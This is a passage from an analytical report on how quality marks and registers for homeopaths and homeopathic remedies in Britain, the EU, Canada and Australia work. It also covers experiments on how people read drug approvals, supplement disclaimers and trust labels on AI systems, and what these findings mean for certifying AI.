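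In October 2019 the chief executive and the medical director of NHS England, which runs the health service there, made the same point more forcefully in a letter to the Authority opposing a further renewal. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS England expresses concern over accreditation of homeopaths* (2019) quotes their concession that the Society "may appear to meet some of the PSA's procedural standards" although the basis of its practice was "fundamentally flawed". They accepted that judging remedies was not the Authority's job, but could not see how the Society could inspire public confidence when the health service advised against homeopathy. The BMJ's *Homeopathy should have professional accreditation revoked, NHS leaders urge* (2019) quotes them as saying that accreditation gave "a false impression to the public" that the treatments were scientifically established. Lab News' *NHS England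 urges homeopathy ban* (2019) reported that the High Court agreed in the same month to review the accreditation. The Authority renewed it anyway, with the February 2020 condition, and suspended it eleven months later.

This history gives mixed support to the theories of certification. Economists would worry that fees had captured the programme, which got about half its income from the registers it accredited and was due to lose its government subsidy in April 2021. It suspended a paying client, the Society, three months before that date, which counts against capture. But the Society was a small client, with some 1,300 members in a programme covering over 90,000 practitioners. Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts that inspection grows lighter once a mark has become customary. Here it grew heavier, but only after a court case, a letter from the head of the health service and years of complaints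 from campaigners, and few certifiers have such persistent critics.

### A test of public benefit

In July 2021 the Authority dropped its rule against considering whether therapies help. An organisation seeking the mark must now pass a "public interest" test. The Authority's *Supplementary guidance* (2021) requires evidence that the members' activities are likely to be beneficial, evidence that the register's rules keep any harms in check, and a commitment not to make unproven claims.

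The register has to show that a claimed benefit is more likely than not to be real. Assessors then grade the evidence, with systematic reviews and peer-reviewed research in the strongest category and anecdotes in the weakest. They rate each part of the test green, amber or red. For benefit, green means authoritative bodies have concluded from independent research that the activity helps. Red means there is very little or no evidence of benefit, or an authoritative body does not recommend the activity. The guidance names the NHS and NICE, the institute that advises the NHS on which treatments to use, as examples of such bodies. Both had already come out against homeopathy, so the Society would very probably have got a red for benefit. After a red rating, a panel decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks, so refusal is not automatic.

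The Society withdrew on 23 July 2021 without ever facing the new test. It said in a statement, reproduced in *The Society of Homeopaths withdraws from the Professional Standards Authority* (Ernst, 2021), that accreditation had given "additional assurance to our members and their patients". The campaign group Good Thinking, which had complained about the Society's members, credits the test with driving it out. That is plausible, but the Society also had to meet a demanding list of conditions before its suspension could end, and those alone might have led it to leave.

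The Complementary and Natural Healthcare Council, an organisation that stayed, is a better guide to how strict the test is. It registers about 6,450 practitioners of therapies including massage, reflexology, reiki (in which the practitioner claims to channel energy through the hands) and craniosacral therapy (a light manipulation of the head and spine). The Authority's *Decision on whether accreditation is in the public interest* (2023) reviews the evidence for each therapy. Some of the evidence is respectable. NICE recommends considering the Alexander Technique, a method of teaching posture and movement, for people with Parkinson's disease who have trouble with balance, and hypnotherapy for some patients with irritable bowel syndrome. The council offered studies on pelvic pain and migraine for craniosacral therapy, but the advertising regulator said it had seen no evidence that the therapy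 could improve health at all.

The panel agreed that evidence of effectiveness was limited, but found potential benefits in all the therapies and passed the register. In the case of reiki, one review had found reasonably strong evidence that it beats a placebo, but some of the studies suggested that patients benefited from the practitioner's time and attention rather than from any "energy". The panel decided that this made little difference, because judging efficacy was not the Authority's role. A therapy can therefore pass if people feel better after it, whether or not the therapy itself was responsible. That may be all a hospice needs to know if it wants to comfort patients, but someone choosing between reiki and a doctor sees the same mark and needs to know far more.

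The Authority also checked the websites of about 65 of the council's members, a random sample of about 1%. About half appeared to depart from advertising guidance, though with a sample that small the true share could easily be anywhere from about 40% to 60%. Some sites suggested that a therapy could help with cancer, and others offered to diagnose autism in children. The council had previously acted on advertising only after a ruling by Trading Standards, the local officials who enforce consumer law, and the Authority had accepted that policy. It now approved the register on condition that the council strengthen its checks and show that the proportion of problem websites was falling.

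Two years later, according to the Authority's *Targeted Review* (2025), the council still met the standard, but the Authority was still asking it for data to show whether misleading advertising was declining. The request was now a recommendation, which the scheme uses for something that could be better, and no longer a condition, which it uses for a standard not met. The mark remained in place throughout, and a patient looking at it could not have told that about half the sampled websites had failed the check.

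The Authority has since tightened its wording. Its *Standard on Accreditation of a voluntary register* now asks for "objective evidence that service users benefit from the practice". Yet when the Authority's *Accredited Registers* FAQ page addresses whether the mark means that a therapy works, it still says that the Authority makes no judgements on efficacy, then explains that it does assess evidence of benefits. Both statements are accurate because a patient benefiting is different from a treatment working, but very few patients will know that.

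### Protection or endorsement

The case for recognising disputed practitioners starts from the fact that people see them anyway. A survey cited by the Authority found that the share of people in England seeing complementary practitioners rose from 12% to 16% between 2005 and 2015, and in a related survey 70% of those who had seen one had referred themselves. These patients are better off if the practitioner is trained and insured and they have somewhere to complain. An accredited register will also refuse a practitioner whom another accredited register has struck off. But Britain's voluntary scheme cannot stop that person from working, which employers and some of the registers regard as a serious weakness.

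Support for regulating these professions is broad. Carè, Steel and Wardle (2021), in *Stakeholder attitudes to the regulation of traditional and complementary medicine professions*, reviewed 60 studies from 15 countries covering patients, practitioners, doctors and others. Support for regulation ranged from 15% to 95%, with a median of 61%, while median opposition was 14%. The main reasons people gave were protecting the public, raising standards, protecting job titles and gaining acceptance from conventional medicine. Some supporters therefore want regulation because it confers standing, which counts against the claim that it is only about protection.

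Some supporters of the scheme share the view of critics of alternative medicine that a mark endorses the therapy. The counselling association BACP, which supports the scheme, told the Authority that accreditation "inevitably suggests endorsement" of an occupation, according to BACP's *PSA Accredited Registers programme consultation*. In BACP's survey of its members, 75.6% agreed that the Authority should take evidence of effectiveness into account. Occupations with good evidence have a practical reason to want this, because a mark that also covers homeopaths is less useful to a sport rehabilitator. In the Authority's *Benefits vs risks* (2022), the head of the sport rehabilitators' association welcomes the new test because the public could not previously see which of the newer occupations had research behind them.

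The worry about endorsement matters less if few people notice the mark, and for years few did. The Authority's own research in March 2020 found low awareness of the programme, and people mostly chose practitioners on the recommendation of family and friends. Few employers used it either, and one reason the Authority identified was that accreditation did not go far enough to give them assurance. The programme also covered only about 90,000 of some two million people in unregulated health and care roles. An obscure mark misleads few patients, but it also protects few, since patients who don't know about it can't use it to avoid a bad practitioner. Both sides of the dispute therefore depend on how well known the mark is, more than they usually admit, because publicity would increase both the protection and any false impression.

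The people who did notice the mark were in institutions. Parliament received the Society's evidence, and NHS leaders were worried enough to write a letter. Low public awareness is less reassuring than it sounds, because institutions can pass a mark's influence on to patients who have never heard of it, as Washington's insurance law did with licences.

Minnesota gets some of the protection of licensing with less of the endorsement. *Legal Issues Regarding Unlicensed Health Care Practices and Nutritional Supplements* (McIntyre, Binek and colleagues, 2009) describes how, since 1999, the state has set rules of conduct for unlicensed health practitioners while protecting the public's right to use them. Officials can discipline someone who harms or deceives a client even though the state has not approved the occupation, and practitioners get no title or seal to advertise. But the state does not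 test anyone's competence beforehand and can act only after someone has behaved badly, so the approach suits massage better than treatments that involve needles.

### Which came first

Respectability may have led to the licensing of these therapies, rather than resulting from it. McIntyre and colleagues say that many US states licensed acupuncture, massage and naturopathy because the public was already using them. They cite a 2007 study of how many Americans used alternative medicine, which is too late to explain the first acupuncture laws, passed in the 1970s. Still, lawmakers are more likely to create a licence for an occupation with many practitioners and satisfied clients than for an obscure one. The naturopathic organisations that Dunn and colleagues surveyed thought that the attitudes of decision-makers and the opinions of other health professions were among the strongest influences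 on regulation. If so, insurance rebates might be more common in countries that regulate naturopaths simply because those countries already viewed naturopaths favourably.

Suppose that 6% of a state's residents saw a naturopath in 2000, 8% in 2005, when the state began licensing naturopaths, and 10% in 2010. A study that compared only 2005 with 2010 would attribute the rise of two percentage points to licensing, although use had been growing just as fast before. Comparing the state with a neighbour that did not license naturopaths could also mislead, because growing demand may be why only one of them passed a licensing law. A more convincing study would compare states where a licensing bill narrowly passed with states where a similar bill narrowly failed, after checking that use had been rising at the same rate in both groups.

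Licensing chiropractors or homeopaths could raise or lower use of their services. A licence reassures patients and brings in insurance money, which should raise use. It also keeps out people who cannot afford the training, which reduces the number of practitioners and raises prices. Some of any apparent rise in use may come from better counting, since officials can count licensed practitioners far more easily than unlicensed ones.

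Insurance payment probably affects use a good deal, whatever effect the licence has by itself. Dunn and colleagues note that in Switzerland, where nearly 8% of people consult a naturopath, use was markedly higher among patients whose insurance covered it. Where a statute ties payment to the licence, as Washington's does, licensing could therefore raise use without changing anybody's opinion of the therapy. Therapies can also be popular without licensing or insurance payment. About 6% of Australians see a naturopath, although Australia does not regulate the occupation, and the increase in the use of complementary medicine in England from 2005 came more than ten years after Parliament recognised chiropractors.

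Withdrawing a mark is a better test of whether it attracts patients than granting one, because a withdrawal is less likely to follow a change in demand. When the Society of Homeopaths lost its mark in January 2021, its members kept the same training, remedies and right to practise. If the mark had been bringing them patients, their bookings should have fallen compared with those of practitioners on registers that kept it. The pandemic disrupted appointments in 2021, so researchers would need to compare homeopaths with other private therapists working under the same restrictions. Few people had heard of the mark, so any fall was probably small. The Society may have lost more by no longer being able to cite its accreditation in evidence to Parliament.

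## Registers of homeopathic and other remedies

The Society of Homeopaths lost its quality mark in 2021, but this did not affect the remedies its members prescribe. Medicines regulators decide separately whether those can be sold, often without testing whether they work. The omission is deliberate, as regulators in Europe, Canada and Australia chose what to check and published the rules.

### The EU's simplified route

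The maker of an ordinary medicine must normally submit clinical trials before selling it. Articles 14 and 15 of the European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), the code for medicines in its member states, let makers of some homeopathic products skip these trials.

1. The product must be for use by mouth or externally, and neither the label nor any accompanying information may name a condition that it treats.
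2. It must be dilute enough to guarantee safety. It may contain no more than one part in 10,000 of the mother tincture, the concentrated liquid that the maker starts from. A stricter limit can apply to drugs that normally need a prescription: a hundredth of the smallest ordinary dose. If that dose is 5 mg, the remedy may contain at most 0.05 mg.
3. The maker submits a file showing how it obtains the starting material and dilutes it, that one batch matches the next, and how long the product keeps. The file must also justify the homeopathic use from published literature, which books by homeopaths can supply.
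4. Officials assess the file under many of the usual rules, but Article 14 exempts it from proof of therapeutic efficacy.

Most remedies pass the dilution check easily. Homeopaths commonly dilute in steps of 1 in 100, each called "C", so two steps reach the legal limit. A 30C remedy has gone through thirty steps, which leaves one part in 10<sup>60</sup>. If the maker started with 342 grams of table sugar, or about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> molecules, on average less than one molecule would remain after twelve steps. This is good reason to expect the pills to be neither poisonous nor effective. The British Pharmacological Society (2007) complained that consumers are unlikely to know what "30C" means.

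The ban on naming a medical use is linked to the missing proof of efficacy. The *Explanatory Memorandum to the Medicines for Human Use* (2006), from the British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), explains that applicants supply no data on efficacy because the products may not have "indications", the conditions that a medicine is meant to treat. According to the MHRA's *Labelling requirements for homeopathic products*, the packet must carry the words "Homeopathic medicinal product without approved therapeutic indications".

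Formally, there is no assurance gap, because officials checked the manufacture and dilution and the maker claims nothing more on the packet. But the British advertising guidance, the MHRA's *Homeopathic Medicines*, allows general reference books on homeopathy at the point of sale, so a customer can look up what the pills are supposed to treat without the maker having claimed anything.

The EU is revising this law. Van Bael & Bellis (2026), a law firm, reported in March that a committee of member states had approved the text of a new directive. The European Medicines Agency's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation* describes a transition period lasting until 2028.

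### Britain's licence based on tradition

Article 16 lets each country adapt its rules on trials for other homeopathic products to homeopathy as practised there. Britain did so in 2006. At the time it had almost 3,000 homeopathic products with "licences of right", which the state had given to every medicine already on the market in 1971. The labels on these products could name the conditions they were for, but the labels on about 200 newer products that had come through the simplified route could not. Two identical remedies could have different labels, depending on when they first went on sale.

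Under the 2006 national rules, any maker could apply to name a minor condition, one that people can treat without a doctor. According to the MHRA's memorandum, the maker could establish efficacy through study reports, published literature or "homoeopathic provings". In a proving, healthy volunteers take a substance and record any symptoms. Homeopaths count these records as evidence because they believe that a substance that causes a symptom in healthy people relieves it in sick ones. Anyone who doubts that principle has no reason to accept a proving as evidence that the remedy helps.

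The MHRA appears to have done little checking. It set its fees to reflect the cost of its work, and they ran from £480 to £1,219 per application, which would pay for a few days of an official's time.

The memorandum also acknowledged that the national rules were optional under EU law, and warned that the homeopathic industry could not expand as it wished without them. It argued that consistent labels would confuse patients less, but found "no strong public health reasons for taking action".

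### The 2010 inquiry and the arnica label

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee concluded in 2010 that homeopathic products perform no better than placebos. It doubted that the national rules had a public health rationale, and the MHRA's own memorandum is good evidence for that doubt. It also wanted the MHRA to stop accepting provings and to close its separate licensing schemes for homeopathy. The committee argued that licensing a placebo gives the product some of the status of a medicine and helps it get into pharmacies.

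Arnica Montana 30C, a pill, was then the only product licensed under the national rules. Its label presented it as a traditional homeopathic remedy for sprains, aching muscles and bruises. The MHRA had approved it partly because of a test of the label with members of the public. Quackometer's *The MHRA and the Labeling of Homeopathic Products*, a critic's blog post, quotes an exchange in which the MP Evan Harris pressed the regulator on this test. Harris asked whether an average person would take the label to mean that the pills would help, and an official answered by reading out what the label said.

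The committee's criticism was similar. Its published summary, the UK Parliament's *MPs urge government to withdraw NHS funding of homeopathy* (2010), described some of the testing as barely more than a "superficial comprehension test", and the committee found that other parts actively misled participants. The testing lacked validity because someone who reads the label and correctly answers "it's for bruises" may also now believe that the pills heal bruises. The committee wanted any future test to establish whether readers understood that the pills contain no active ingredient and that there is no evidence that they work.

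The UK Government replied in *Government Response to the Science and Technology Committee report 'Evidence Check 2'* (2010). It argued that if the MHRA held homeopathic products to the normal standard, they would have to leave the market as medicines, and unregulated and possibly unsafe products might replace them. Regulation also gave the MHRA power over sellers' claims, which it had used to remove homeopathic products promoted for preventing malaria and treating cancer. The government denied that registration implied endorsement, but promised to review the labelling rules.

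The malaria and cancer cases are the strongest part of this defence, because people who rely on a placebo for either disease may die. The government's two other arguments are weaker. It said that EU law obliged Britain to have a scheme, but this was true only of the simplified route, not of the optional national rules. It also said that naming a minor condition helps keep people from using the pills for serious ones, but a warning against using them for serious illness would do that without suggesting that they relieve sprains.

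The official wording has since become more candid. The MHRA's November 2020 advertising guidance states that makers of homeopathic products need not demonstrate efficacy under any of the British schemes, and it bars phrases such as "effective for". The MHRA's *Register a homeopathic medicine* now asks applicants under the national rules for evidence of use within the British homeopathic tradition, and they can still name the condition the product is meant to treat.

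### An invented remedy in Canada

Canada requires a licence for every homeopathic medicine, and the licence number appears on the label. In 2015 reporters from CBC Marketplace, a consumer programme on public television, reported that they had obtained a licence for a product they had made up. They called it Nighton and said it treated fever, pain and inflammation in babies and children. They submitted pages copied from a 1902 homeopathic reference book as evidence. Health Canada, the federal health department, approved the product about five months later.

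The fault was in the standard, and a more careful official would probably have approved Nighton too. The rules allowed makers to base claims on traditional or homeopathic use, and an old homeopathic manual is evidence of that. Nighton was fake mainly in the sense that nobody had ever sold it, and the evidence for it may have been no worse than the evidence for remedies already in pharmacies. Health Canada (2015) responded that such products are generally low-risk and meant for minor conditions that people treat themselves. That is poor reassurance about fever in a baby, which can be a sign of serious infection.

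A single approval cannot show how often Health Canada would approve an invented product. But if it normally rejected nine in ten such applications, reporters who applied once would have had only a 10% chance of success. Health Canada has since changed its rules, and its *Evidence for homeopathic medicines* includes updated requirements, dated July 2022, for homeopathic products that make higher-risk claims.

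The Canadian number also implies more than the European one. The Canadian Paediatric Society tells parents on its website, Caring for Kids, that a licensed product is "safe and effective when used according to the instructions on the label". A parent who believes this about a homeopathic fever remedy has not read too much into the number, because paediatricians told them that is what it means.

### Australia's listed medicines

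In Australia, vitamins, herbal products, traditional Chinese medicines and some sunscreens carry an "AUST L" number, which means they are on the national register as listed medicines. The regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, tells the public that companies can sell these products without it first checking their safety, quality or effectiveness. Each company certifies that its product follows the rules and that the company holds evidence for the product's claims. The regulator controls the ingredients and the permitted claims, and it rejected all eight applications for new ones that it finished reviewing in the two years to June 2025.

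The Therapeutic Goods Administration then reviews a small number of products already on the register. According to its *Performance Report 2024-25* (2026), it reached a verdict on 123 listed medicines that year and found breaches in 71 of them, or 58%. The year before, it found breaches in 69 of 96, or 72%. In 2024-25, 36 of the 71 medicines with breaches left the register, nearly all because the company cancelled the listing after hearing about the breaches. The companies corrected the other 35.

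The regulator chooses which products to review partly on the basis of complaints and other warning signs, so the 58% figure does not apply to listed medicines as a whole. The fall from 72% may reflect a review of less suspicious products rather than an improvement, because investigations of such signs led to about half of the completed reviews in 2023-24 but only about a quarter in 2024-25. The totals also count labelling faults and missing evidence together as breaches.

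The regulator's contacts with companies, including mass emails, covered 698 listings that year. That was about 4% of the register, which implies roughly 17,000 listings. At 123 verdicts a year, the regulator would need more than a century to review them all. But reviewing 100 products picked at random would be enough to estimate the rate of breaches to within about ten percentage points. The Professional Standards Authority used a random sample in a similar way for practitioners' websites in Britain.

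Australia has stricter routes, but companies rarely use them. In 2024-25 companies added 2,143 medicines by self-certification, while the regulator approved three new complementary medicines after a full evaluation and one after assessing only its efficacy. Products that make stronger claims have to take a stricter route, so the imbalance partly reflects how modest most claims are. But a company can also choose a modest claim to avoid a stricter evaluation.

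### Whether buyers think the remedies work

These records cover what officials and companies did, so they cannot show what a customer infers from a registration number on a packet. The Commons committee thought that licensing may make a remedy more credible to patients. The government replied that registration does not imply endorsement, but a customer may still take the number to mean more than the regulator intends. The government's own Chief Scientific Adviser, whose views appear in the same reply, expected people to assume that any treatment the health service offers will work. Neither side cited a survey of buyers, and the MHRA had asked the wrong question in its label test.

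To measure how registration affects trust in homeopathic remedies, researchers would need to show people packets that are identical except for a registration number and ask whether they think anyone has tested the contents. Experiments on label disclaimers compare different wordings in the same way. British shoppers spent about £32 million on homeopathic remedies in 2004, but sales would not settle the question, because buyers may have been following a friend's advice without noticing the licence.

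### Which reasons carry over to AI

There is a case for registering untested remedies even if nobody believes in them. A useless herb can still poison people, and Australia requires clearance before sale for batches that may contain aristolochic acids, which are toxic. British packets must show the batch number, the registration number and the holder's address, so officials can trace a bad batch to its source. Registration can also help with recalls. According to testimony to a committee of the House of Commons of Canada, there were 100 voluntary safety recalls of licensed natural health products between 2021 and 2023, which shows that licensed products can be unsafe but also that companies could pull them from sale. The testimony also described an online search that found the equivalent of 3,800 improper advertisements, 2,070 of which made forbidden claims about cancer, so licensing had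 not stopped sellers from breaking the rules.

Traceability is the part of a remedy register that carries over best to AI systems. If a hospital's chatbot recommended a dangerous dose, a register could show who supplied it and which other hospitals to warn. But a company can change an AI model overnight and keep its name, unlike a pill, which stays the same after it leaves the factory. An entry would need a version number, and the rules would have to define when an update counts as a new product. If the company runs the model on its own computers, it could recall it much faster than a pill by switching it off for everybody, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

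The purity argument applies poorly to AI. Copies of a model are normally identical, and confirming this would not help officials predict how the model behaves. AI also has no counterpart to the dilution rule. European officials can skip the efficacy test at little direct risk because they know from the recipe that a 30C pill is harmless in itself, but no recipe can establish this for a capable AI model. A register that relied on developers' own statements about safety would therefore omit the safety check that homeopathic registers do make. It would be closer to Australia's list, where companies vouch for their own products, and would need random reviews even more than that list does.

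In Britain, advertisements for remedies with licences of right may not mention the medicines regulator, the MHRA. A similar rule would be easy to apply to AI, and could stop a company from advertising its system's registration as official approval. But a hospital manager who found the system on the register might still assume it had been approved.

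## Experiments on how people read seals and disclaimers

For years British officials and MPs disagreed about what shoppers infer from a licensed homeopathic remedy, but neither side tested this by showing shoppers two versions of the packet. Researchers have run that kind of experiment on other marks, including drug approvals, notices on dietary supplements and, more recently, seals on AI systems. Many of these experiments measure only whether people like a product better with a mark on it. A few also show whether people concluded more than the evidence they saw supported.

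### What approval means to patients and doctors

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug that helps only modestly if its benefits outweigh its risks. Many Americans think the standard is higher. In a randomised internet trial of about 3,000 people by Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, 39% believed that the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and many believed that approved drugs have no serious side effects (Henry, 2011, *Even brief explanations help patients make better medication decisions*).

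The trial also tested whether short explanations would help people choose between drugs. One covered surrogate outcomes, which are measurements such as cholesterol level that stand in for what patients care about, such as avoiding a heart attack. Another covered the uncertain safety of new drugs. Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public* quotes the conclusion that the explanations improved people's choices, and that neutral explanations worked as well as ones that steered the reader. According to Medical Xpress' *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits* (2011), Schwartz and Woloshin thought such explanations were short enough for television advertisements, but acknowledged that participants' choices were hypothetical.

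An explanation can improve someone's choice without correcting their belief. Someone who reads a sentence about surrogate outcomes can pick the better-tested drug and still think that the FDA approves only excellent medicines. That person would again trust approval too much when the next drug came without an explanation.

*What Do Doctors Know About FDA Drug Approval Standards* (Deak, 2016) reports that Kesselheim and colleagues found major gaps in understanding of approval standards even among doctors. They surveyed American internists and specialists, and 692 of the 1,148 they contacted replied. The real gaps may be wider if the doctors who didn't reply were less interested in the subject. Doctors rely on FDA approvals every working day, whereas a hospital manager buying a chatbot may never have seen an AI certificate before.

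The doctors also misunderstood the FDA's "breakthrough therapy" label. The FDA uses it to speed up development when a drug for a serious illness seems to have an advantage over existing treatments. Live Science reported that the label does not necessarily mean a drug is effective or helps patients live longer. *A Randomized Trial Testing US Food and Drug Administration "Breakthrough" Language* (2015), by Tamar Krishnamurti and colleagues, tested how the public interprets the word. The trial's registration, *FDA "Breakthrough Drugs"*, lists 458 participants in five groups, about 90 in each.

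According to The Rheumatologist, every group read the same facts about a lung cancer drug: the size of the trial, the share of patients whose tumours shrank (about half), how long the effect lasted (seven months), and side effects including nausea and vomiting. One group read nothing else. For a second group the researchers added the word "promising", and for a third "breakthrough". The last two groups also read "breakthrough", but one was warned that continued approval might depend on further trials, and the other that it did depend on them.

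In an experiment reported by Fierce Pharma, 11% of people who read only the facts about a drug thought it "very effective", compared with about 25% of those who also read the word "breakthrough" or "promising". The share who called the evidence strong rose from 43% to as much as 60%. All the groups had the same evidence, so the added word caused the extra confidence. "Breakthrough" is a legal designation, while "promising" is an adjective that the FDA often uses in press releases. Because both raised confidence, readers may have been responding to an upbeat tone more than to official status.

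Consultant360's *FDA's 'breakthrough drug' terminology confuses the public* reports that 31% of those who read only "breakthrough" wrongly believed the drug was proven to save lives, compared with 10% to 16% of those who also read a warning. Krishnamurti concluded that simple, clearly worded disclosures can reduce such errors. Editorialists commenting on the study, quoted by Reuters (2015), wanted Congress and the FDA to drop the word altogether.

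When offered two drugs for a life-threatening condition, more than 90% of participants chose the one described as a breakthrough. That choice was reasonable for people with little else to go on, because the FDA gives that label to drugs that show some sign of an advantage. But it was a mistake to believe that the drug was proven to save lives.

### Notices that nobody has checked

American dietary supplements carry a small-print disclaimer that begins "This statement has not been evaluated by the Food and Drug Administration". In 2015 Kesselheim and colleagues published a review of 11 studies of how consumers respond to it. Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter's *Supplement Disclaimers Make Little Impact* reports that people mostly ignored the disclaimer and wrongly believed that the government vouches for the products. MM+M adds that it did not change how safe people thought a supplement was,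 and that many dismissed it as the maker's protection against lawsuits. FDA approval did make people think a product was safer.

Telling people about a check raised their trust, but telling them that nobody had checked did not lower it. This suggests that a disclaimer may not be enough to correct excessive trust in a register, which is relevant to the no-endorsement notice in California's AI auditing law.

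Labels can also mislead without making a false statement. Supplement makers may print phrases such as "heart health", which the law treats as claims about general wellness. EMJ's *Supplement Labels Overstate Heart Health Benefits* describes a large survey in which consumers took such phrases to mean that the product could prevent or treat disease. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices American advertising, tries to deal with this by examining the claims an advertisement implies as well as those it states, and it applies the same principles to homeopathic products. An advertiser therefore cannot rely on the literal wording if buyers take it to mean something else. By contrast, the MHRA official who defended the arnica label did so by reading its wording aloud.

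Researchers disagree about whether disclaimers can work. Green and Armstrong's *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising* (2012) found no evidence that consumers benefit from government-mandated disclaimers, and argued that warnings against a behaviour often encourage it. But an earlier FTC study, summarised in The Tan Sheet's *Health Claims Conveying Limits To Scientific Support Evaluated In FTC Study*, found that "strong" disclaimers can significantly change how much scientific proof people think lies behind a health claim, and Krishnamurti's warnings also worked.

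The wording probably explains part of the difference. Krishnamurti's warnings told readers that the drug was still unproven, which directly contradicts the belief that it is proven to save lives. The supplement notice states that an agency has not evaluated a statement, and readers have to work out what that implies. Attention probably explains the rest. People in a survey read a paragraph because a researcher has asked them to, while shoppers rarely study the back of a bottle, so a warning that halves an error in a survey may reduce it much less on a packet.

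### Seals on AI systems

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 Swiss adults who matched the census for age and gender, and 81% preferred an AI system with a label to one without. Each participant picked one high-stakes scenario, such as an AI that diagnoses illness or screens job applicants, and one low-stakes scenario, such as music recommendations. They rated their trust in each system from 0 to 100, then learned about the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss certificate for digital services, and rated both again as if the systems had earned it. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 in the high-stakes scenarios and from 67 to 73 in the low-stakes ones.

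This design has no comparison group. Participants who rate a system, read about a label and then rate the system again can guess what the researchers expect, which may explain some of the rise in ratings.

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided the problem by assigning people to conditions at random. In their first experiment, 128 people recruited through social media and direct messages imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI called MyJob to sort applications. Those who saw a "trustworthy AI" label rated their trust and their willingness to use the system about one point higher on a seven-point scale. The second experiment, with 232 people recruited the same way, produced much bigger effects. A plain label raised willingness to use MyJob by 2.2 points, and a more detailed one raised it by 2.5.

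The third experiment is the most reliable, with 846 participants who resembled the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. The detailed label raised willingness by only half to three-quarters of a point, less than a third of its effect in the second experiment. Stakes made no detectable difference, contrary to what Scharowski and colleagues had found. Participants who had seen a labelled system trusted an unlabelled one less. The researchers had told everyone which systems had not received a label, so buyers who simply see no label might react differently.

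Two other experiments found little or no general effect. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not raise trust in AI, except among people who trusted the institution that issued them. This response is roughly sensible, provided that the trusted institutions are also the careful ones.

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could give any part of it to a bank's adviser to invest. The adviser was a human or one of three versions of an AI called FinBot. One version came with no information about quality checks, another with a certificate from TÜV, a German inspection body best known for testing cars, stating that FinBot followed appropriate processes, and the third with a mathematical proof that it gave correct results.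 On average, people invested €51,673 with the FinBot that had no information about checks, €54,454 with the certified one and €56,020 with the one that had a proof. Differences this small could easily be chance, but with only about 130 people in each group, the experiment could not rule out that a certificate attracts an extra €10,000 or so.

The wording may explain why this certificate did so little. Tausch and colleagues told participants that it "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". De Almeida and colleagues told theirs that a panel of experts had checked the system against criteria for trustworthy AI, which sounds like a much fuller assurance. If so, plainly stating a certificate's limits is enough to stop people over-trusting it. But no group in the FinBot experiment saw the certificate without that disclaimer, so this remains a guess. Participants may also have already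 trusted the bank so much that a seal added nothing.

### Whether readers can tell a strong certificate from a weak one

A rise in trust does not by itself show that people read too much into a seal. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that a trust rating of 49 out of 100 meant a 49% belief that a system is safe. A certificate should raise that belief to about 53% if the certifier passes 95% of safe systems and 80% of unsafe ones, and to about 90% if it passes 95% of safe systems and only 10% of unsafe ones. The Swiss participants' average of 58 would then be slightly too high for the first certifier and far too low for the second.

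Participants in the Swiss study showed some signs of reading more into the label than it covers. The Digital Trust Label has 35 criteria on security, data protection, continuity of service and fair treatment of users. None of them concerns whether a diagnosis is correct, yet trust rose most in the scenarios where a wrong answer would do the most harm. Worries about data are a legitimate part of trust, so some of that rise may be justified. Scharowski and colleagues also interviewed 12 people, some of whom noticed that accuracy was missing and feared "blind trust". Eleven of the 12 understood "security" roughly as the label defines it, but only two understood "fair user interaction" that way. In the survey, 55% agreed that the label dealt with their concerns.

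Tausch and colleagues cite research from 1999 on WebTrust, a seal that accountants gave to websites with sound business and security practices. Shoppers who saw the seal expected better products, though it did not cover product quality. The hospital manager who reads a dosing certificate as proof that a chatbot is safe for patients makes the same kind of mistake.

The FinBot experiment gives the most direct comparison of a weak mark, a process certificate, with a strong one, a formal proof. A process certificate shows that a company followed certain procedures, while a formal proof can establish that FinBot never recommends a risky portfolio to any customer who wants to avoid risk. Yet average trust was 3.06 out of 5 for the certified version, 3.04 for the proven one and 3.16 for the one with no checks at all. The median investment was €65,000 with the proven version and €50,000 with the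 other two, but people tended to choose round numbers, so a few different answers can move the median by thousands of euros. Tausch and colleagues suggest that seals might affect behaviour without people noticing, but their data neither confirm nor exclude this.

The proof's one reliable effect was that people who read about it felt more confident that they understood how FinBot worked, scoring 3.30 out of 5 against 2.95 for those who read nothing about checks. The materials had not explained the proof in any depth. Wischnewski and colleagues had also found that people understood seals for formal verification least, although verification was what they most wanted.

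De Almeida and colleagues' second experiment compared two labels that both certified the system as trustworthy. The more detailed one also listed the European Union's seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and it raised trust by about half a point more. Knowing what a check covered gives people some reason to trust it more. But the list doesn't show how thorough the check was, since a lax certifier could print the same one.

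Two experiments found that people trust AI products more when labels give them higher grades. In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2025) showed 102 people fictional smart fridges and voice assistants labelled as having low, intermediate or high data security and privacy. People trusted written labels more than graphical ones, but would pay a larger premium for a better grade when the label was graphical. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) tested a traffic-light label for general trustworthiness on 100 people. Trust, intention to use and the price people would pay all rose with the rating.

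A grade therefore distinguishes a product that barely passed from one that passed easily, which an ordinary certificate does not. It does not show whether the grader was any good, because a green light from a careless certifier looks the same as one from a careful certifier.

In both of Pfeuffer's experiments, people rated products with no label about the same as products with the middle grade, amber. If grading is voluntary, a company that expects a red grade does better by staying out, since buyers will treat its unlabelled product as amber. This result and the supplement studies suggest that people assume a fair amount of checking even when they see no mark. Some of the assurance gap may therefore exist before certification, and a low grade could narrow it.

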